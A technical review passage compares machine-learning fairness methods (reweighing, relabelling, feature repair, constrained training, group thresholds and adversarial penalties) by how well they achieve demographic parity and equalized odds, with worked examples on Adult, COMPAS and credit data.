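Results on real data are less clear-cut. Yu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 30 random splits of eight datasets, comparing groups defined by sex, race, age or two of these together. Each cell below gives the medians of the average odds difference, TPR gap and accuracy for yes-or-no decisions on the test data.

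| Data | Ordinary | Reweighing | FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.14, 0.19, 0.85 | 0.08, 0.17, 0.84 | 0.03, 0.08, 0.81 |
| COMPAS | 0.31, 0.23, 0.67 | 0.07, 0.11, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.07, 0.66 |
| Bank marketing | 0.09, 0.13, 0.90 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.84 |
| German credit | 0.29, 0.25, 0.76 | 0.16, 0.12, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.72 |
| Credit-card default | 0.06, 0.04, 0.81 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.81 | 0.13, 0.17, 0.69 |

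FairBalance clearly helped on Adult and also had the smallest gaps on COMPAS and bank marketing. On the credit-card data it widened both gaps and lowered accuracy by 12 points, even though the average odds difference in the scores fell from 0.08 to 0.01. This can happen because FairBalance's guarantee applies only to scores, and decisions also depend on a threshold. Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance for equalized odds, but these results make reweighing a reasonable first choice where accuracy matters or a small TPR gap is the main aim.

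### Relabelling

Kamiran and Calders also proposed changing the labels, which they call *massaging*. They first train a model to score everyone. In the disadvantaged group, they change the highest-scoring negative labels to positive, and in the other group they change the same number of the lowest-scoring positive labels to negative. Changing the borderline cases should do the least damage to accuracy. The number of changes needed in each group is

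(difference in base rates) × N₀ × N₁ / N,

where N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes and N is their total. On the Adult counts this comes to 691. The data would then contain 1,281 women labelled as high earners, the same number as reweighing produces by weights, but more than half of them did not earn over $50,000.

In Kamiran and Calders' experiments on Adult, relabelling and *preferential sampling* both gave better trade-offs between accuracy and parity than reweighing. Preferential sampling duplicates or removes borderline examples instead of giving the same weight to everyone who shares a group and label. With a decision tree, it reduced the parity gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 percent.

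Relabelling works against equalized odds if the original labels are right. A model that reproduced the new Adult labels perfectly would select 23.6 percent of each sex. Measured against the original labels, it would wrongly select 14 percent of the women who are not high earners and none of the men who are not. It would miss 21 percent of high-earning men and no high-earning women. A team that wants equalized odds can justify changing labels only to correct mistakes, whichever group the mistakes favour.

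### Feature repair

Feldman and colleagues' *disparate impact remover* changes the features but not the labels. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, describe it as an edit that preserves each person's rank within their group. For weekly working hours, for example, the method finds where a woman ranks among women and gives her the value at that rank in a distribution common to both sexes. A woman at the 80th percentile of women and a man at the 80th percentile of men therefore get the same number of hours.

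After a full repair, the feature has the same distribution in both groups, so a model that uses only this feature satisfies demographic parity at any threshold. With several features, matching each one's distribution may not ensure parity, because their combinations can still differ between groups. For example, working hours may correlate with education in one group but not in the other.

For equalized odds, the repair would have to match the groups' distributions separately within each label. High-earning women would be aligned with high-earning men, and the other women with the other men. If high earners worked longer hours, the group with more of them would rightly keep higher average hours. But this repair requires each person's label, which a lender doesn't have for a new applicant. The lender would have to learn a transformation that uses only the features, which amounts to learning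 a representation that is independent of A given Y.

Oldfield and colleagues compared four methods in their benchmark, FairPrep. Reweighing removed the gap between groups in the rate of positive labels on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. On Adult, a method that randomly changes features and labels, with limits on how much it alters each record, reduced the gap from 0.195 to 0.050. A cluster-based representation closed the gap on German credit by giving all 1,000 applicants a positive label, which makes the data useless for training. Feature repair left the gap unchanged, and Oldfield and colleagues conclude that it has little effect on its own. Their comparison can't support this conclusion because it measured parity in the labels, which feature repair doesn't change. Testing feature repair requires training a model on the repaired features and measuring the gap in its predictions.

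Newer weighting methods also differ by metric. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes FairWASP, which searches for whole-number weights that keep the dataset close to the original while holding the demographic parity gap below a chosen limit. *FairReweighing* (2025) addresses numerical labels and targets *separation*, another name for the equalized odds condition. It uses density estimates because people can't simply be counted by label when the labels are numerical.

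### When balancing fails

Reweighing assumes that breaking the link between group and label leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether this holds depends on the causal relationships in the data. A sufficient condition is that, in the original data, the features useful for prediction are independent of the group among people with the same label. Balancing then preserves equalized odds for those features and adds demographic parity, although the parity holds only in the balanced data.

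The condition is plausible when the label causes the features. For example, a handwritten digit determines the shape of the ink. Schrouff and colleagues added red or blue noise, strongly linked to the answer, to images of digits and trained models to tell whether each digit was below five. Balancing reduced the equalized odds gap between the colours, averaged over the two labels, from 0.54 to 0.02. When the colour of the noise depended on the digit as well as on the group, the gap was still 0.55 after balancing.

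When the features cause the label, balancing the training data can make the features depend on group membership when they didn't before. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and half of each group are skilled. The employer favours skilled applicants and applicants from group A = 1, so it hires 60 people from that group and 20 from the other.

| | A = 0: people | A = 0: weighted | A = 1: people | A = 1: weighted |
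|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, hired | 20 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Skilled, not hired | 30 | 22.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Unskilled, hired | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Unskilled, not hired | 50 | 37.5 | 35 | 52.5 |

After reweighing, 40 percent of each group are hired, as intended. But 62.5 percent of group A = 0 now count as skilled, compared with 37.5 percent of group A = 1, because hired applicants from the disfavoured group are more likely to be skilled and the weights double their influence. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. After balancing, a statistical test detected no dependence between group and label (p = 0.34) but did detect one between group and feature (p < 0.0001), which had been independent before.

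A rule that selects every skilled person satisfies demographic parity exactly among the real applicants, but has a demographic parity gap of 25 percentage points in the weighted data. A team that reweighed the data and then added a demographic parity adversary would therefore train the model not to use skill, the one feature it could use fairly.

Schrouff and colleagues observed this kind of interference when they predicted whether readers would find Amazon reviews helpful. They marked each review's group by adding letters to common words. On the original data, a penalty that pushed predictions towards independence from the group made accuracy stable when the link between group and label changed. On balanced data, moderate amounts of the same penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower overall. For tasks with this causal structure, they recommend using the penalty without balancing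 the data first.

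## How do training constraints and decision thresholds differ between the metrics?

Reweighing sets its weights once, before training, from counts of group and label, and has no step to correct a finished model that still fails the metric. Constrained training measures the model's selection or error rates, changes the weights and trains again. Threshold methods adjust the decisions of a finished model without retraining it. In both constrained training and threshold methods, demographic parity compares whole groups, while equalized odds compares people with the same label across groups, which takes more data and sometimes requires random decisions.

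### One equation per group, or one per group and label

The standard method of constrained training comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It "reduces" fair classification to a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples, so it works with any model that accepts weights. The designer states the metric as equations that the model must satisfy while making as few errors as possible. Parity takes one equation per group:

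P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1), for every group a.

Equalized odds takes one per group and label:

Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and label y.

With two groups, demographic parity requires two equations and equalized odds requires four. Each equation compares a group with an average rather than with the other group. In the bank's original model, each group's selection rate is 12 percentage points from the average of 46 percent. The designer also sets how far a group may be from the average, and a tolerance of 5 points can leave a gap of up to 10 points between the groups. Adversarial debiasing doesn't offer this direct control, because its weight α has no fixed relation to the size of the remaining gap.

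Equal opportunity fits the same form, with equations for one label value only. Calibration and predictive parity don't, because they group people by the model's prediction, which changes with the model. A designer can impose demographic parity and equalized odds together, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty if the constraints contradict each other.

### How a constraint becomes a cost

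Each equation gets a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a price for violating it. In the parity case λ_a is positive if the model selects group a too often and negative if it selects the group too rarely. The prices enter training as a change in the cost of approving someone. Without constraints, approving a defaulter costs 1, refusing a repayer costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Parity adds this amount to the cost of approving anyone in group a:

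λ_a / p_a − (sum of λ over all groups),

where p_a is the group's share of the data. The second term is there because every approval also raises the average with which the equation compares the group. For equalized odds the added amount is

λ_ay / p_ay − (sum of λ over all groups with label y) / p_y,

where p_ay is the share of people in group a with label y, and p_y is the share of everyone with that label. The parity adjustment depends on A alone, and the equalized odds adjustment depends on A and Y.

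The costs for the bank's 200 borrowers might look like this. The adjustment sizes are illustrative, but their proportions follow from the formulas.

| Borrower | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving: no constraint | Parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, A = 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Repaid, A = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defaulted, A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Defaulted, A = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

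An ordinary training program can use these costs by labeling each person with the lower-cost decision and weighting the person by the difference between the two costs. Under parity, a repayer from group A = 0 gets a weight of 1.2 and a repayer from group A = 1 gets a weight of 0.8. If an adjustment exceeds 1, refusal has the lower cost even for a repayer, so the program trains on that person with the label reversed to refusal.

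Both metrics require adjustments in the same direction here because the original model favours group A = 1 on every rate. They differ on the bank's second model, which satisfies parity but makes more errors of both kinds in group A = 1. Parity requires no adjustment to this model. Equalized odds lowers the training penalty for approving repayers from group A = 1 and raises it for approving defaulters from that group, and does the reverse in the other group. With adjustments of 0.2, everyone in group A = 1 gets a weight of 1.2 and everyone in group A = 0 gets a weight of 0.8. Training therefore puts more emphasis on fitting group A = 1. If the features don't allow better predictions for group A = 1, the weights on group A = 0 can keep falling to zero, and the model satisfies equalized odds by getting worse at predicting group A = 0.

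Agarwal and colleagues observe in a footnote that the weights used in reweighing are one possible setting of the equalized odds adjustments, but not of the parity adjustments. On the Adult counts, reweighing gives high-earning women a weight of 2.17 and other women 0.86, which correspond to adjustments of −1.17 and −0.14. A parity adjustment would have to be the same for both groups of women. This fits the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, in which reweighing narrowed the gap in false negative rates much more than the parity gap.

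### The training loop

Agarwal and colleagues find the right multipliers for the fairness constraints through a game in which a *learner* picks a model and an *auditor* sets the multipliers.

1. The auditor starts with equal prices for being above and below each average. They cancel, so the first model is the ordinary one.
2. The learner trains a model on the current costs.
3. The auditor measures how far that model misses each equation. It raises the prices of the violated constraints by an exponential rule, which keeps the total below a fixed limit B.
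4. The learner trains again on the new costs, and the two steps repeat.
5. The game stops when neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice so far.

The result is a mixture of all the models trained along the way. For each applicant, the bank picks one of these models at random and uses its prediction. A mixture may satisfy the constraints with fewer errors than any single model could. Mixing also guarantees that the error on the training data is close to the lowest any mixture could reach within the tolerance. A larger B reduces the remaining violation but requires more rounds.

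Equalized odds takes little more computing time than demographic parity. With two groups, the bound on the number of rounds is proportional to log 5 for demographic parity and log 9 for equalized odds, an increase of about a third.

With a mixture, two applicants with identical records can get different answers, and the bank no longer has a single score for ranking people or setting interest rates. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared mixtures with another fairness method at predicting incomes in Alabama. When performance was measured by accuracy, the mixtures were competitive, and for age they had better trade-offs on equalized odds and equal opportunity. They did much worse than the other method when performance was measured by ranking (AUC).

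A team that wants one fixed model can try a grid of penalty weights and keep the model with the best balance. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation. The models their searches found did nearly as well as the mixtures of models on test data, but sometimes did not reach the lowest disparity on the training data.

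In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) play the same game with gradient steps, which suits neural networks. In each batch, they add up the predicted probabilities for each group, then add random noise to the totals so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The noise is the same size for every total, so it distorts small totals most. Demographic parity needs totals only by group, while equalized odds would need them by group and label. About one in nine women in the Adult data is a high earner, so the noise would be about nine times as large relative to their number as to the number of all women.

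### How much data each metric needs

Small groups limit enforcement even without added noise. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data will miss it somewhat on new people, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the size of the miss depends on how many people each equation averages over. For parity it shrinks in proportion to

1/√n_a + 1/√n,

where n_a is the size of group a and n the size of the whole dataset. For equalized odds it shrinks in proportion to

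1/√n_ay + 1/√n_y,

where n_ay is the number of people in group a with label y, and n_y the number of people with that label. Parity is therefore only as reliable as the smallest group allows, and equalized odds only as reliable as the smallest combination of group and label.

In the Adult test data, as counted by Zhang and colleagues, the smallest group is the 5,421 women, and the smallest combination of sex and income is the 590 high-earning women. The first term is therefore three times as large for equalized odds as for demographic parity (√(5,421/590) = 3.0), and the whole expression is 2.7 times as large. Going by the first term, a researcher would need about nine times as many women to estimate their true positive rate as precisely as the current sample allows for their selection rate.

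The actual sampling errors differ even more, because a rate near one half varies more between samples than a rate near zero. The ordinary model selects 8.2 percent of women, with a 95 percent margin of about 0.7 points. It correctly identifies 55 percent of high-earning women, with a margin of about 4 points. The parity gap of 17.2 points is known to within about 1 point, while the 8.2-point gap in true positive rates could be anywhere between 4 and 13 points.

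With smaller samples, the choice of metric can determine whether a test detects a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing fixed limits on the parity gap with a statistical test. It uses a confidence interval based on the normal distribution for large groups and Bayesian simulation for small ones. Applying the normal interval to the bank's original model gives the results below. The error-rate results are rough because some of the counts are small.

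| Gap | People compared | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100 and 100 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.37 |
| True positive rate | 40 and 60 | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| False positive rate | 60 and 40 | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.30 |

The 200 borrowers are enough to show that the model violates demographic parity. But the bank has too few repayers and defaulters in each group to tell whether the error rates are equal, as equalized odds requires.

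Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If the model refuses 90 percent, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused. These limits apply to selection rates, but the same reasoning would apply to error rates if only group members who share a label were counted.

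Auditors handle this by setting minimum counts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which tests whether fairness audits give the same verdict when the same model runs under different numerical settings, requires 100 records per group for selection rates. For error rates, it also requires 30 people with each label. At the base rate for women in the Adult dataset, a sample would need about 276 women to include 30 high earners. Estimates that meet these minimums can still be imprecise. In the audit's diabetes data, some comparisons of true positive rates by race are based on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in another. If both rates were near 50%, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way, and more in practice because some patients appear twice. The sampling margins also helped predict which pass-or-fail verdicts would change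 with the numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the 5-point limit changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

### Experiments with constrained training

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on the Adult data, COMPAS, a Dutch census and a study of 20,649 US law students' bar exam results. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on three quarters of each dataset and measured errors and fairness violations on the rest. On the Adult data, they also tested four groups defined by sex and race together.

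Within statistical uncertainty, the method matched or beat every alternative on both metrics. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little increase in error, though the Dutch census was the main exception. For demographic parity, another method often beat relabelling on both error and disparity. No other method beat reweighing on both, but reweighing often left substantial disparity, as one would expect when the weights are not revised in light of the model's predictions.

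*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to labels with more than two values, such as five levels of obesity. Each possible prediction then needs its own constraints, since equal rates for one level don't imply equal rates for the rest. With two groups and K label values, the paper's system has 4K inequalities for demographic parity (20 for five levels) and 4K² for equalized odds (100 for five levels), because equalized odds compares every predicted value within every true value.

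The experiments used logistic regressions on seven datasets with three or more label values. All versions reduced bias on every dataset by all three bias measures, and they preserved predictive quality except on the two datasets with the most label values, one of which was the obesity data. The version trained for equalized odds had an unbeaten trade-off between bias and predictive quality in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and measure, more than any other version. The version trained for parity had one in 11.

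On three datasets with yes-or-no labels, each version did best on the metric it was trained for. On Adult, where base rates differ widely, training for demographic parity made the error-rate measures worse than in the ordinary model. Boubekraoui and colleagues also imposed both metrics together, with a tolerance. This reduced every measure on all three datasets, but usually by less than training for that measure alone. One of the three measures is the average odds difference, in which gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

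### Group thresholds and ROC curves

For a model that receives A and estimates probabilities well, the parity costs amount to a separate approval threshold for each group. Suppose an applicant will repay with probability r. Under the parity costs in the table, approving someone from group A = 1 has an expected cost of (1 − r) + 0.2 and refusing has an expected cost of r, so the bank should approve if r exceeds 0.6. For group A = 0, the threshold is 0.4. The equalized odds costs lead to thresholds of 0.62 and 0.38. A bank that already has good scores could set such thresholds directly, without retraining.

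Hardt and colleagues developed this kind of post-processing for equalized odds and equal opportunity. They explain it with the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which shows the error rates a score can produce at different thresholds. Each group's curve is plotted on the same axes that Bargh and colleagues used, with the false positive rate across and the true positive rate up. When the threshold is so high that nobody qualifies, both rates are zero. They rise as the threshold falls, and the curve ends in the upper right corner, where everyone qualifies. A useful score gives a curve that rises steeply before it flattens, while a score with no information gives one that follows the diagonal.

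Each group has its own curve, and a threshold picks a point on it. The metrics differ in which points they allow.

- Demographic parity needs points with the same selection rate. To approve 46 percent of each group, the bank approves the 46 highest scorers out of every 100. It can set these thresholds without labels, although it needs labels to work out which selection rate is best.
- Equal opportunity needs points at the same height. If the curves are continuous, such points always exist, so one threshold per group is enough.
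- Equalized odds needs the same point for every group. Two thresholds can achieve this only where the curves meet, and apart from the corners they may never meet, or may meet only where the error rates are poor.

Randomizing some decisions lets a bank reach error rates that no single threshold gives. Suppose the bank approves everyone in a group with a score above 0.7, refuses everyone below 0.5, and tosses a coin for those in between. The group's error rates then lie halfway between those for the two thresholds. By varying the thresholds and the odds of the coin, the bank can reach any point between the diagonal and the group's ROC curve and, where the curve dips, any point up to the straight line across the dip. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank must choose one point that lies in this region for every group.

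The best such point lies on whichever curve is lower there. Under equalized odds, the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst therefore sets the limit for everyone. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which predicted defaults most accurately for white borrowers. A lender could still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds, which left it with about 80 percent of its maximum profit. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender can recover the lost profit only by collecting data that predict better for the other groups. However, some white borrowers who would repay also lose access to loans under equalized odds, without anyone else gaining it.

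### A worked example on the Adult data

The ordinary income model of Zhang and colleagues gives a test case with real counts. Only its yes-or-no predictions are available, so each group has a single point instead of a curve. The false positive rate and true positive rate are 0.025 and 0.551 for women, and 0.092 and 0.633 for men. Randomly rejecting some of the people predicted positive moves a group's point in a straight line towards (0, 0), and randomly accepting some of those predicted negative moves it in a straight line towards (1, 1).

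Women have fewer false positives and men have more true positives, so neither group can simply copy the other. The line from the men's point to (0, 0) is

TPR = 6.91 × FPR,

and the line from the women's point to (1, 1) is

TPR = 0.539 + 0.461 × FPR.

The men's and women's lines cross at a false positive rate of 0.084 and a true positive rate of 0.578, the most accurate point that both groups can reach. Moving left along the men's line would lose more true positives than it would avoid false positives, and moving right along the women's line would add far more false positives than true ones.

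To get there, a system would randomly reject 8.7 percent of the men predicted to be high earners and randomly accept 6.0 percent of the women predicted not to be. It would reject about 241 men, 180 of whom are actually high earners, and accept about 300 women, 16 of whom are high earners. Overall accuracy would fall from 86.0 to 83.6 percent.

The same geometry gives the most accurate adjustment for each of the other metrics. In each cell with two values, the value for women comes first.

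| Target | Random change | FPR | TPR | Selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.025, 0.092 | 0.551, 0.633 | 8.2%, 25.4% | 86.0% |
| Demographic parity | accept 18.7% of women predicted negative | 0.208, 0.092 | 0.635, 0.633 | 25.4%, 25.4% | 80.9% |
| Equal opportunity | reject 13.0% of men predicted positive | 0.025, 0.080 | 0.551, 0.551 | 8.2%, 22.1% | 84.9% |
| Equalized odds | both, at 6.0% and 8.7% | 0.084, 0.084 | 0.578, 0.578 | 13.7%, 23.2% | 83.6% |

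Equal opportunity leaves the selection of women unchanged and lowers the selection rate of high-earning men to match that of high-earning women. Demographic parity instead selects another 932 women, only about 50 of whom are high earners, which opens a gap of nearly 12 points in false positive rates. The true positive rates in the parity row are equal only by coincidence.

A system with access to scores would do better than one that picks women at random, because it could lower the threshold for women and accept those just below the original one, who are more likely to be high earners. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the score when one is available. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial training, which used the full features, kept accuracy at 84.5 percent but left small differences in error rates. The random adjustment removes those differences, but only on average and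 only for the people whose counts were used to calculate it. On a new sample, uncertainty about the women's true positive rate alone could bring back a gap of several percentage points.

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) build on the same geometry. They first choose a target point in each group's region. These points can differ between groups if the designer allows a tolerance. Parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are all linear in the true and false positive rates, so a standard linear program finds the best targets. Predictive parity is a ratio of such terms, so they solve the program for a range of fixed values. They then mix thresholds to reach the targets while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. For comparison, the equalized odds adjustment on Adult changes about 3 percent of all decisions.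 On COMPAS and a newer census dataset, their method approximately satisfied parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with few changes and a nearly optimal loss of accuracy. They caution that thresholds estimated from small samples can be very sensitive to noise.

### Is it enough to adjust a finished model?

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is the best possible estimate of the outcome from all the features and the protected attribute A, some adjustment of it is the most accurate equalized odds predictor. If the score is close to the best, the loss in accuracy is small. Real scores aren't guaranteed to be that good, and Agarwal and colleagues object that adjusting an ordinary model may not find the most accurate fair one. A model trained without constraints may not use a feature that would help distinguish repayers from defaulters in one group, and changing the thresholds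 can't recover that information.

In their experiments, post-processing reduced disparity more reliably than the alternatives, to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its errors were sometimes higher than those of constrained training at a similar disparity. Boubekraoui and colleagues found a larger difference when labels took many values. They tested Blackbox, a post-processing method that extends equalized odds adjustment to that setting. It left more bias than constrained training on every dataset, and predicted less well. On a combined score of fairness and predictive quality, it did worse than a logistic regression with no mitigation.

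Agarwal and colleagues gave every method access to A at decision time to make the comparison fair. In practice, the methods differ most in whether they need that access. Group thresholds require the bank to know which group an applicant belongs to, and using that knowledge may be unlawful. Constrained training and adversarial debiasing need A only during training, unless the designer includes A among the features.

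*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) shows how post-processing can also work without A by estimating it. For parity, the method needs the probability of each group given a person's features. If an applicant has an estimated 80 percent chance of belonging to group A = 1, the parity adjustments in the bank's table combine to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the cut-off is 0.56. For equalized odds, the method needs the probability of each combination of group and label given the features, which is harder to estimate because some combinations are rare.

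Estimating A changes which applicants the correction burdens. An applicant from group A = 0 who resembles the other group would face a cut-off of 0.56, whereas a known member of group A = 0 would face 0.4. Constrained training without A as an input has the same effect, even without an explicit estimate, because the model can adjust for a group only through features that indicate group membership.

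| Method | Needed to fit it | Needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training, parity | features, labels and A, with enough people in each group | features and a random draw of the model |
| Constrained training, equalized odds | the same, with enough people for each group and label | features and a random draw of the model |
| Group thresholds, parity | scores and A, plus labels to choose the best selection rate | score and A |
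| Group thresholds, equal opportunity | scores, A and labels | score and A |
| Group thresholds, equalized odds | scores, A and labels | score, A and usually a random draw |
| Chzhen and colleagues without A, parity | estimates of Y and of A from the features | features and a random draw |
| Chzhen and colleagues without A, equalized odds | estimates of A and Y jointly from the features | features and a random draw |

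Group thresholds require the least information to fit. The bank needs only a table of scores, groups and outcomes, so a bank that buys its scores from an outside company can use group thresholds without seeing the model or its features. Hardt and colleagues add that the table can consist of totals, which makes individual records easier to protect.

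## How closely do mitigation methods reach the metric they target?

A bank that fits a separate threshold for each group can satisfy its metric almost exactly on the data it used to fit them. Methods that change training usually leave a larger gap, and its size depends on the data, the tuning and the training run. On the Adult data, penalties added to the training loss bring the demographic parity gap below 3 percentage points, but most widen the gap in true positive rates. For equalized odds, no method did better than group thresholds applied to an accurate model in a comparison of 11,000 models. Adversarial training works in some tests, but it ends far from its target in published examples from two popular toolkits.

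Most of these figures come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with older ones, which the researchers may have tuned less carefully. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often compare new methods with the same few existing ones, most of them proposed between 2016 and 2019.

### An adversary trained on synthetic tasks

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, from August 2026, reports results for an adversarial method on 132 prediction tasks. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many datasets. Given a new table with labels for some rows, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training.

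The new method, FairTFM, adds an adversary to pretraining. For each of 300,000 synthetic datasets, the training program removes a random feature and treats it as the protected attribute. One part of the network predicts the label from a shared representation, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute from it. A *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the layers that produce the shared representation, so training removes information about the attribute. The weight λ controls how strongly training does this.

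The adversary never receives Y because it reads the representation of a person whose label is hidden. That makes demographic parity the natural target. The paper nevertheless defines a fair representation as independent of A given Y, and it measures all three gaps. The averages below cover 120 US census tasks, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

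| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5, no mitigation | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), no mitigation | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |

With λ = 25, FairTFM had half TabPFN's parity gap, but its accuracy was 8 points lower, partly because its network is much smaller. On ten of the tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as a network of the same size without an adversary. Although FairPFN, an earlier model, was trained for a causal definition of fairness rather than for parity, it had the smallest parity gap. It was also the worst at ranking people, with an AUC of 0.695.

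The error-rate gaps shrank along with the parity gap, as they did when Wadsworth and colleagues trained a parity adversary on recidivism data. They shrank by different amounts. With λ = 25, true positive rates differed by only 2.5 points on average, but the equalized odds gap of 7.2 points means false positive rates still differed by at least 4.7.

On 12 more tasks, including Adult and COMPAS, the paper compares FairTFM with XGBoost under the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues. Each row below gives the tolerance setting with the smallest gap on the targeted metric.

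| XGBoost's target | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Demographic parity | 0.777 | 0.695 | 0.062 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Equalized odds | 0.778 | 0.702 | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.068 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.070 |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy. The parity constraint reduced the error-rate gaps more than the constraints designed for them did. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had smaller gaps than any of these (0.049 for parity and 0.056 for equalized odds), at an accuracy of 0.752.

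This is weak evidence against constrained training, because the tolerance had almost no effect. XGBoost's parity gap was 0.068 with a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.066 with a tolerance of 0.90. A tolerance of 0.90 permits almost any gap, so the gap should have stayed close to the unconstrained 0.100. The setting probably didn't control the constraint as intended. The AUC also fell to about 0.70 at every tolerance, which suggests that the constrained models returned yes-or-no answers instead of scores. If so, most of the drop comes from the output format rather than the fairness constraint.

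### Parity penalties and the true positive rate

Penalties are a simpler way to target parity than an adversary. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compares five penalties over ten random data splits, adding each to a neural network's loss. The simplest penalizes the difference between the groups' average predictions. Two others measure the dependence between prediction and group, using mutual information and a kernel method called HSIC. A fourth compares the groups' representations, and the paper's own penalty compares their full score distributions. None of the penalties uses the label. These are the results on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, in percent and percentage points.

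| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Average predictions | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Representations | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Score distributions | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All five penalties nearly achieved demographic parity but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Four of them widened the gap in true positive rates between groups, and the simplest more than doubled it. Because the groups have different base rates, enforcing demographic parity had to leave some error rate unequal between them.

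The fifth penalty closed both gaps, so the difference must appear in the false positive rates. If this model distinguished high earners about as well as Zhang and colleagues' debiased model, its false positive rate would have to be at least 9 points higher for women than for men. A team that checked only the two gaps in the table would miss this difference.

The side effect depends on the data. The simplest penalty widened the true positive rate gap in two of six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, both income predictions compared by sex, and narrowed it in the other four. It also ended further from parity on COMPAS, which has only 6,172 records, leaving gaps of 5.8 points by sex and 8.7 by race.

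### Group thresholds under equalized odds

Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two mistakes in earlier studies made group thresholds look worse than they were. Researchers had long assumed that methods built into training would beat thresholds. The earlier studies often required thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods to keep a gap. These studies also compared methods that started from different models, so a method could win because its underlying model was more accurate.

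To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. To correct the second, they took each model trained for fairness and chose the group thresholds that maximized its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, shows how good the model's scores are. They could then pick the model with the best scores and apply fair thresholds to it.

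They used five census tasks with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, plus a medical survey. For each census task, they trained 1,000 models by running 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 settings each. The target was equalized odds across four racial groups, measured by the largest difference between any two groups in either error rate. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points. With only the two largest groups, the gap was 16 points.

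On every task, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. On three of the five tasks, that model came from a fairness method, which helped by producing better scores for the thresholds to be applied to. Training boosted trees with constraints took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

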